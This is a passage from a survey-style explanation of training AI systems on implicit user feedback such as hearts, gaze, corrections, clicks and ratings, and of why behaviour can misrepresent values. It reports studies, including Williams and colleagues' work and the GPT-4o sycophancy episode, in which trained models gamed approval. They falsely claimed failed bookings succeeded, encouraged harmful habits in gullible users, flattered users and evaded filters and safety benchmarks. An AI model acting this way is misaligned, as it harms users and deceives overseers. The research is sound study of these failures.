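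Han and colleagues then used the predictor as one of three objectives in training, together with a helpfulness score (weight 0.7) and a safety score (weight 0.3). They tried three weights for hearts and tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
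| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The gain at the lower weight is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye in conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

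Less obviously, the tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, so safety depended on the separate safety score. A similar problem became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a rule that counts hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A weighted sum lets a model make up for a less helpful answer with a warmer farewell. The rule would prevent this, but they haven't tested it.

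### Mouse and eye movements

People also react to an answer as they read it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid online workers as they asked chatbots 1,336 multi-turn questions. Ten times a second, a website logged the position of the mouse and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better.

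Chang and colleagues tried to predict these choices. Models given only the text predicted correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the answers came from good chatbots and seldom differed much in quality. Accuracy rose to 64% when the models were also given features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to finish it.

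The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases they later used for testing. Accuracy was 61% when they kept every feature.

They also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. The last column shows how much this raised the quality of the models' answers, which GPT-4.1-mini rated on a ten-point scale.

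| Source of preferences | Prediction accuracy | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' stated choices | | 0.11 |

Oddly, models trained on predictions of the workers' choices did better than models trained on the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues think this is because predictions come with a level of confidence, which their training method used to give clear cases more weight. Better knowledge of what people prefer may therefore explain only part of the gain.

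The two signals raise different privacy concerns. Gaze tracking requires a camera pointed at the user's face, and in this study it added about one percentage point of accuracy and made the trained models worse, which is little benefit for such an intrusive measurement. Mouse tracking is more useful, but users can't see it happening. Besides preferences, it can reveal how fast someone reads or whether they read at all. The workers had agreed to the recording, but Chang and colleagues warn that companies might collect the same data without asking.

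Much of the mouse signal seems to come from scrolling, because people have to move the mouse over a long answer to read the rest. A service could therefore try storing only the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached, instead of the mouse movements. Nobody has yet shown how much accuracy this would lose.

### One person's corrections over many conversations

All the methods so far pool feedback from many people. In November 2026, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, used one person's requests for changes to adapt a model to that person. They assume that when a user steps in, the next answer is better on average:

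E[U(x, answer after) − U(x, answer before)] > 0

Here E is the average over the user's interventions, and x is the original request. Individual revisions may fail or follow a change of topic.

UPSHIFT's condition resembles the averaged form of the α-informative condition, which also tolerates false comparisons but is stronger in two ways. Apart from any slack, the α-informative condition requires the average gain to close a fraction α of the gap to the best answer, while UPSHIFT's allows any average gain above zero. It also averages over the user's possible reactions within each context, while UPSHIFT's averages across contexts too, so good revisions of emails can offset revisions of code that always make the code worse. UPSHIFT's assumption therefore doesn't lead to a bound on regret.

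The method itself is surprisingly close to the preference perceptron. As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. For each past conversation, UPSHIFT averages these over the first answer and over the last, then subtracts the first average from the second. The mean of these differences over S conversations is the user's direction:

v = (1/S) · Σ [h(last answer) − h(first answer)]

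With h as the feature map, this is the sum of the perceptron's updates divided by S. The perceptron uses the sum to choose the next object, so later corrections deal with the errors that remain, whereas UPSHIFT collects every correction before it changes anything. UPSHIFT then adds a small multiple of v to the hidden states whenever the model answers that user. The model's weights stay the same, and the old conversations don't have to be in the prompt.

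The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users, each based on a public LinkedIn profile. A language model played each user in 60 conversations with the assistant. Another language model then read the profile and judged answers on new topics. For a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, the best setting raised the Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

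This gain seems to come mainly from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, rather than from personalization. Wang and colleagues also gave five of the users directions learned from other people, and the users' own directions did better by only 32 to 72 Elo points, depending on the setting. That corresponds to winning about 55% to 60% of comparisons.

LinkedIn profiles also don't show what kind of answers a person likes, so the simulated users' tastes, and the judge's idea of those tastes, were guesses by language models. And a single direction can't make emails shorter and proofs longer for the same person. For that, the system would need several directions and a way to choose between them, much as the email assistant in the previous section stored different preferences for different contexts.

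### Choosing signals and testing the gain

The table shows how a builder might use each signal. The weights are starting points, since no study has compared all these signals on the same system.

| Signal | How to use it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answer that the user accepted | As a comparison, with the user's clarification included in the request | Full |
| Complaint about an error in the original task | To correct default behaviour, after checking that the complaint is right | Full |
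| Complaint that adds a personal wish | For that user, in similar contexts | Low until the wish recurs |
| Complaint without a reason | To mark the old answer as worse than a new one, if a judge agrees | Low |
| Thanks or hearts | To compare versions of the system | At most about a tenth of the total weight in training |
| Reading time and scrolling | To support another signal, with the user's consent | Low |
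| Webcam gaze | Not at all | None |
| Silence | Only after estimating how often satisfied users stay silent | None by default |

Testing how much a model gains from users' replies requires a suitable comparison. To find out whether complaints matter, the builder should train a second model in the same way on random old answers. To find out whether their content matters, the builder should train a third model on the same requests with the complaints hidden. To test personalisation, the builder should compare the user's model with one adapted to somebody else.

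The test requests should include long, detailed ones, because learning from complaints did harm there. Judges should compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and should see only the user's original request. The evaluation should also track answer length, follow-up questions and any phrase that suddenly becomes more common. Counting "bye" would have revealed the problem with heart reactions even at the lower weight.

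The signal used for training shouldn't be the only measure of success, and changes in a rare signal also take a lot of data to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in hearts, from 1,000 to 1,100 per million answers, requires about 1.6 million answers from each version. If users prefer the new version 55% of the time, about 800 blind comparisons give the same chance of detecting that preference.

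## Checking whether behaviour reveals what the user values

A system can predict people's clicks, edits and replies well and still be wrong about what they value. Depending on its task, it may need to learn only which object is best to show, the order of all the objects, or both their order and the size of the differences in value between them.

### What comparisons can identify

The regret bound covers only the best object, so regret can fall to zero while the system is wrong about everything else. In the four-round example, the perceptron learned to show C but still scored A and B equally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for someone who watches another person learn. An observer who knows only that the person's average regret goes to zero can work out the person's preferred action in each situation and nothing more.

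The system needs the order of the films' values to choose a replacement when the best one is unavailable. If the film worth 10 leaves the catalogue, it should recommend the better of the remaining two. It also needs the size of the differences when a recommendation is risky. Suppose it can recommend either the film worth 4 or an unfamiliar one with an even chance of being worth 2 or 10. The unfamiliar film is worth 6 on average, so it is the better recommendation. If the film worth 4 were worth 9 instead, the order of the three known films would be the same, but that film would be a better recommendation than the unfamiliar one.

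Error-free comparisons show how a user ranks options, but not how far apart the options are in value. A viewer makes the same choices whether three films are worth 2, 4 and 10, or 2, 9 and 10, or 20, 40 and 100. If we assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, enough comparisons between varied objects reveal the ratios of the weights. But the spacing between utilities then comes from the assumption. Cubing every utility changes no choices, so comparisons can't show whether the true utility is the weighted sum or its cube.

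Choice frequencies can reveal how much more a user values one option than another, but only if the model of the noise is right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user picks the better of two films 73% of the time when the gap in value is 1 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed errors, the same percentages would mean that the second gap was only about 5.5 times the first. If a user picks the worse film one time in ten whatever the gap, the frequencies reveal only the order of the user's preferences.

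Some comparisons are easier than others. Nearly everyone would rent a film for £3.99 rather than £4.00, and the Bradley–Terry formula would turn this near-unanimity into a large difference in utility.

We could also ask users how much more they value one option than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that training language models on this kind of cardinal feedback gave better-rated models than training on comparisons alone. It suggests studying how to obtain such feedback from people's willingness to pay or their choices between lotteries. We could offer a viewer either the middle of three films for certain or a lottery that gives the best film with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the films are worth 2, 4 and 10 to the viewer, they should switch to the lottery when p reaches 25%, but if the middle film is worth 9, they should wait until p reaches 87.5%. This works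 only if people treat probabilities consistently.

### Where the gap enters the bound

The errors considered so far have been random. Suppose instead that U measures what a viewer values on reflection, and that some videos attract more clicks than their value warrants. This mismatch counts as slack, which adds (average slack)/α to the preference perceptron's regret bound.

Suppose the system shows videos worth 9.6 when the best is worth 10. Half the time the viewer switches to something worth 0.2 more, and half the time to a celebrity clip worth 0.2 less, so the average gain is zero. With α = 0.5 the required gain is 0.2, so the average slack is 0.2 and adds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to the bound. The rest of the bound shrinks with more data, but the total never falls below 0.4. Lowering α to 0.25 doesn't help, because the slack falls to 0.1 and 0.1/0.25 is still 0.4.

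We can also calculate which differences between behaviour and values do harm. Write B(y) for the pull that an object has on behaviour beyond its value, and suppose that the feedback is strictly α-informative for U + B. Substituting this into the definition of slack gives

ξ ≤ B(ȳ) − (1 − α) · B(y) − α · B(y⋆)

If every object has the same pull, the right-hand side is zero and the guarantee still holds. The slack can be positive only when the objects people switch to have more pull than a weighted average of the object shown and the best one. Lurid thumbnails are therefore less of a problem when every video has an equally lurid one than when only the worst videos have them.

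As Shivaswamy and Joachims note, the slack depends on how we define utility. If we define it as whatever drives clicks, the celebrity clip counts as an improvement by definition. The slack shrinks and the bound can go to zero, but the bound then guarantees only that the system will find what people click. Their study of 16 students avoided this circularity because independent judges scored the results. A click log alone can't show how large the slack is when utility means what users value.

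### Why a preference for simple explanations isn't enough

The same behaviour can fit different combinations of errors and goals, so we may not be able to work out people's errors from their behaviour and correct for them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most of us would say the student underestimated the work, but the behaviour also fits a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

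Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

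This kind of impossibility usually disappears if we prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. But three absurd explanations of the student are also very short:

| Planner | What the student wants |
|---|---|
| Does what the student did, whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what the student did |
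| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly what the student did |

If an explanation fits, running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so the explanation must contain enough information to do that. Each of the three absurd explanations needs little more than a program for the behaviour, so in any reasonable programming language all three are almost as short as the shortest possible explanation.

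Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the realistic explanation is longer, because it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their argument. Such details show that the realistic explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If behaviour comes from values and flawed planning, the shortest program might contain both.

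Another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the realistic explanation and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only a few symbols longer, but the person now wants the opposite of everything. Such a small difference in length depends on the programming language, so it is a poor reason to trust one version over the other. The results of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise don't depend on which rewards a learning algorithm tends to favour.

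### Adding modest assumptions about people

The usual reply is that we know more about people than how they behave. For instance, we know they usually try to get what they want and are moderately good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions can help, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

Coactive learning assumes that users' responses are improvements on average. This rules out the possibility that people want the opposite of what their behaviour suggests, because every correction would then make things worse.

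Shah and colleagues tested how well modest assumptions allow an agent's goals to be inferred from its behaviour. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to infer both how the agents planned and what they wanted. They assumed that each agent planned in the same way on every grid, and also either that the agents were close to optimal or that the rewards on some grids were known.

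The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the perfect agent's next action on new grids.

| Method | Reward, all agents | Reward, perfect agent | Actions predicted, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assume random errors | 80% | 74% | 60% |
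| Learn planning, some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learn planning, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learn planning with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 72% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without either assumption, the network was the best at predicting the perfect agent's actions but by far the worst at inferring its goals. Accurate predictions of behaviour are therefore poor evidence that a system has learned someone's values.

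The two rows above it support the reply, because a rough assumption about competence was enough to recover most of the reward. But the gain over assuming random errors was modest, and the neural network added error of its own. When an exact planner replaced the network, the inferred rewards for the perfect agent earned 98%. Each simulated agent also had one fixed bias, while a real person may plan carefully at work and impulsively at home.

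More varied observations can help if the model of planning is right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant. It also describes cases where we can predict behaviour under new conditions even though several reward functions still fit the observations.

But even a correct model isn't enough for some realistic kinds of planning. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that behaviour generally can't reveal the best course of action for people who discount the future in this way.

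### When impulse and reflection conflict

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of conflict on media platforms. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

In the model, a reflective self decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self can keep the session going. Each item is worth v to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and interest survives each item with probability q. Spending time on an item costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. The expected session length and net utility are

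items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers those that follow. With v = 3 and W = 1, different kinds of content give:

| Content | q | p | Items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
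| As hard to stop as users will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third kinds both double the length of the session, but one doubles the user's utility and the other halves it, so session length alone can't distinguish them. If a platform keeps making its content harder to stop using, engagement will rise until the user's utility reaches zero, and then the user will abruptly quit.

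Longer sessions aren't always bad, because content that is harder to stop may also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to optimal when no content is very hard to stop and all of it has about the same value. Engagement can be a poor measure of value even when users aren't acting on impulse, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

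Under this model, a platform could also estimate p with a simple survey asking users how many videos they want to watch per session. If they want to watch five but watch ten, the excess of five means that p/(1 − p) = 5, so p is about 0.83. The platform shouldn't aim only to minimise this excess, though, since it is also zero for people who never visit.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but it is another assumption that behaviour can't confirm.

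### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking, which predicted engagement such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet, would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

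Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its content and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
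| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, a system that learned from time spent would have moved away from what people said they wanted. The differences are small, and the study shows no sign of this conflict for most topics.

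Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This ranking contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people's considered answers can favour one-sided content too.

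The participants were online workers who installed a browser extension, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The study also measured only their immediate reaction to each tweet. Milli and colleagues point to a large 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

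### Which signals to trust

Asking people what they value is the most direct remedy, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys yield far less data than platforms get from observing behaviour. Survey answers are therefore more useful for checking what clicks mean than for replacing them. For example, a platform could measure whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and rely less on engagement for the kinds of content where they don't.

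A designer can also correct a bias in users' answers. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side.

One compromise is to use behaviour that is rarer but more deliberate. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, only the reflective self decides to open the app, so return visits reveal more about value than session length. Pressing "Do not recommend" also takes more thought than lingering on a video. But a return visit follows hundreds of items, and it is hard to tell which brought the person back. People may also return because their friends are there or their work requires it.

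Another approach keeps all the signals but interprets each one differently. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from its own set of options:

P(the person chooses c) = exp(β · U(c)) / Σ exp(β · U(c′))

Here U(c) is the utility of what the choice leads to, the sum covers all the options the person had, and β measures how reliably they choose. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The options are often implicit:

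| Behaviour | Options | What each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a robot's path | The original and the improved path | That path |
| Pushing a robot arm | Every push the person could have made | The path bent by that push |
| Switching a robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, or the rest of the plan |
| Rewarding or punishing a robot | Reward or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

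When a video starts automatically, the viewer can let it play or stop it. Letting it play takes no effort, so that choice should have a low β. A system that assumed the viewer had picked the video from the whole catalogue would infer far too much from it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong set of options or a wrong model of the person can lead to a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

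We combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the signals are independent once we know the person's utility. Habits break this independence. Suppose a click is right 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and an explicit statement is right 95% of the time, or 19 to 1. Eight clicks multiply to odds of about 26 to 1 and outweigh a statement that the person doesn't want this kind of video. But if all eight come from the same late-night habit, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. The system should limit the total weight of repeated clicks of the same kind.

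People also choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its path instead, so Jeon and colleagues treat the choice to switch it off as further evidence of how bad the robot's plan was.

### A test with users' own judgments

A team can estimate the gap between behaviour and values on its own system:

1. Decide what will count as value before looking at any results. One option is how users rate an item a day later, when they aren't in the middle of a session.
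2. Pick rounds at random, including those in which the user didn't respond. For each round, collect the object shown, the improved object inferred from behaviour, if there was one, and enough other candidates to make ten.
3. The next day, show the user all ten in random order, without saying which is which. Ask them to pick the best and rate each from 0 to 10.
4. Have them rate their favourite again on another day and use the second rating. The highest of ten noisy ratings is usually too high.
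5. Calculate the average gain (the improved object's rating minus that of the object shown) and the average remaining gap (the favourite's rating minus that of the object shown). If the user didn't respond, count the gain as zero.
6. Repeat this as the system learns.

If the gap falls from 4 to 2 while the gain falls from 1 to 0.5, users still close a quarter of the gap on average, so their behaviour remains a useful guide. If the gap is 2 and the gain is zero or negative, more feedback of the same kind probably won't help, and the team needs a different signal or a better rule for interpreting behaviour. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 1,600 rounds are enough to estimate the average gain to within 0.1 points. The team should also calculate these results separately for each type of content, because a good average could hide a problem like the one with political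 tweets.

The team can use the same ratings to check whether the system's scores put the other candidates in the right order, and a few lottery questions to check the size of the differences between scores. Neither check is needed if the system only ever shows its top choice.

To test whether a remedy works, the team should randomly assign users to the old and new versions. It should then compare the share of users who still choose to come back after a month, as well as next-day ratings that neither version was trained on. The test should run long enough to show whether the system is also changing what people want.

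## When the learner changes the behaviour it learns from

The coactive model lets the context change in any way from round to round, but it holds the user's utility function fixed. It also treats whatever the user returns as the result of a search for something better. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe a user and a system that share the goal of getting good results for the user. But a system that earns reward whenever people approve of its results can also succeed by changing what people want, notice or report.

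### How a shifted taste can win

Suppose a news app shows a reader either a sober digest or an outrage feed each day. At first the reader values the digest at 6 and the outrage feed at 2. Seeing the outrage feed once permanently changes their taste, and from the next day they value the digest at 3 and the outrage feed at 9.

The ratings total 60 over ten days of the digest and 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 over ten days of outrage. A system trained on total ratings will choose outrage if it plans at least three days ahead, because the three-day total is 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 for outrage and 18 for the digest.

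We miss the problem if we measure regret by the reader's taste on the day. The outrage feed then has a regret of 4 on the first day and zero afterwards, so its average regret goes to zero. Its regret is 4 every day if we measure by the reader's original taste.

The preference perceptron doesn't plan ahead, because it shows whatever scores highest now, but it could reach the same result by accident. If it shows outrage on the first day, the reader switches to the digest. On the second day it shows the digest, but the reader's taste has changed, so they switch back to outrage. The two updates cancel, which leaves the scores tied again. If the system breaks the tie as it did on the first day, it shows outrage from then on without another correction.

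### Language models trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to win approval in ways that harm the user. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from individual answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

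| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
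| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The third setting comes closest to changing what users want. The booking assistant changes what they notice, and in the other two settings the model tells them what they hoped to hear. In all four settings, the harmful behaviour appeared or grew within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

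Many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users and a few "gameable" ones, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model needed only some cue that distinguished the groups.

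A large majority of sensible users therefore offers little protection. The description of the user is part of the context, so a learner that can respond differently in different contexts can get approval from both groups. If the model had to treat everyone alike, feedback from the 98% would outweigh feedback from the 2%.

Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so it could make a harmful model look safer.

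The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully before the model could learn from them. Filtering often helped, but none of the versions tried worked well in every setting. When users wanted to book trips, it stopped the model from lying about the bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

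Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were gameable. Reading the model's reasoning was also inconclusive, because when the researchers had the therapy model reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the third setting is unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two turns long, because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to exploit a weakness in feedback, but not that it can change someone's tastes over months.

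### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case, the ratings came from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

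The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. (Sycophancy is the usual research term for flattery and undue agreement.) A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025. It said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

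The tests before release missed the problem because none of them measured flattery, and because the trial with a small group of users relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of signal that the training had rewarded. The users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good.

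OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and invite some users to try new versions early. In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

### How much of the flattery comes from feedback

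In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. If training changes the model only slightly, agreement rises when the learned reward is higher, on average, for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct them. To see how often that happens, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

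They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. So the same training signal can increase flattery on some questions and reduce it on others.

This may explain why studies that average over many questions find small effects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three tests of flattery on three open models at each stage of training. Preference training raised the flattery score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. After the earlier stage, in which they learned to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. However, these models learned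 from fixed datasets, not from ratings by the people they were talking to.

Who gives the preferences also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people in three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, often because the user was right. But the datasets differed on false moral or interpersonal claims. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won.

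Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that flattery can increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Williams and colleagues' model used the same kind of cue to pick its targets.

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Distorted beliefs were the most common risk, and the risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received more thumbs-ups than average.

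When there were signs that the harm had happened, approval fell below average for value judgments and actions, but not for beliefs. This makes sense, because people who regret sending a message the chatbot wrote know that something went wrong, while people who have adopted a false belief don't. The study is observational, so it can't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings.

The pattern also appears beyond chatbots that advise individuals. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users, and the models' harmful behaviour increased along with their performance.

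All these measurements depend on what counts as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) shows that common measures of social flattery are closely tied to receptiveness, which includes acknowledging the other person's point of view. A training method that makes a model more receptive could therefore appear to make it more flattering.

### Whose preferences should count

If people's preferences change, someone has to decide which preferences the system should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give each person a changing mental state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, so the total value of what a system does over several days is

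Σₜ R_θ(what happens on day t)

and the answer depends on which θ we use for each day. With fixed preferences there is only one θ, which is why coactive learning never had to choose.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table applies them to the news example, assuming that the reader would have read the digest if the app didn't exist.

| Standard | Taste that judges each day | Choice | Main objection |
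|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reader's taste that day | Outrage | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final | The reader's taste at the end | Outrage | Permits any influence that people end up endorsing |
| Initial | The reader's taste at the start | Digest | Locks in tastes that people might have outgrown |
| Natural | The taste the reader would have had without the system | Digest | Gives up on helping people improve on that taste |
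| No influence | That day's taste, but the system must not alter how tastes develop | Digest | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Short-sighted | That day's taste, with no planning ahead | Digest | Ignores delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Reflective | One taste chosen as the right one, for example after correcting for biases | Depends on the taste chosen | Somebody has to choose it |
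| Unanimous | Every taste the reader could come to have | Digest | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

Several of these standards resemble current practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time standard. Chatbots are usually trained on human comparisons of their answers, which comes close to the final standard because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

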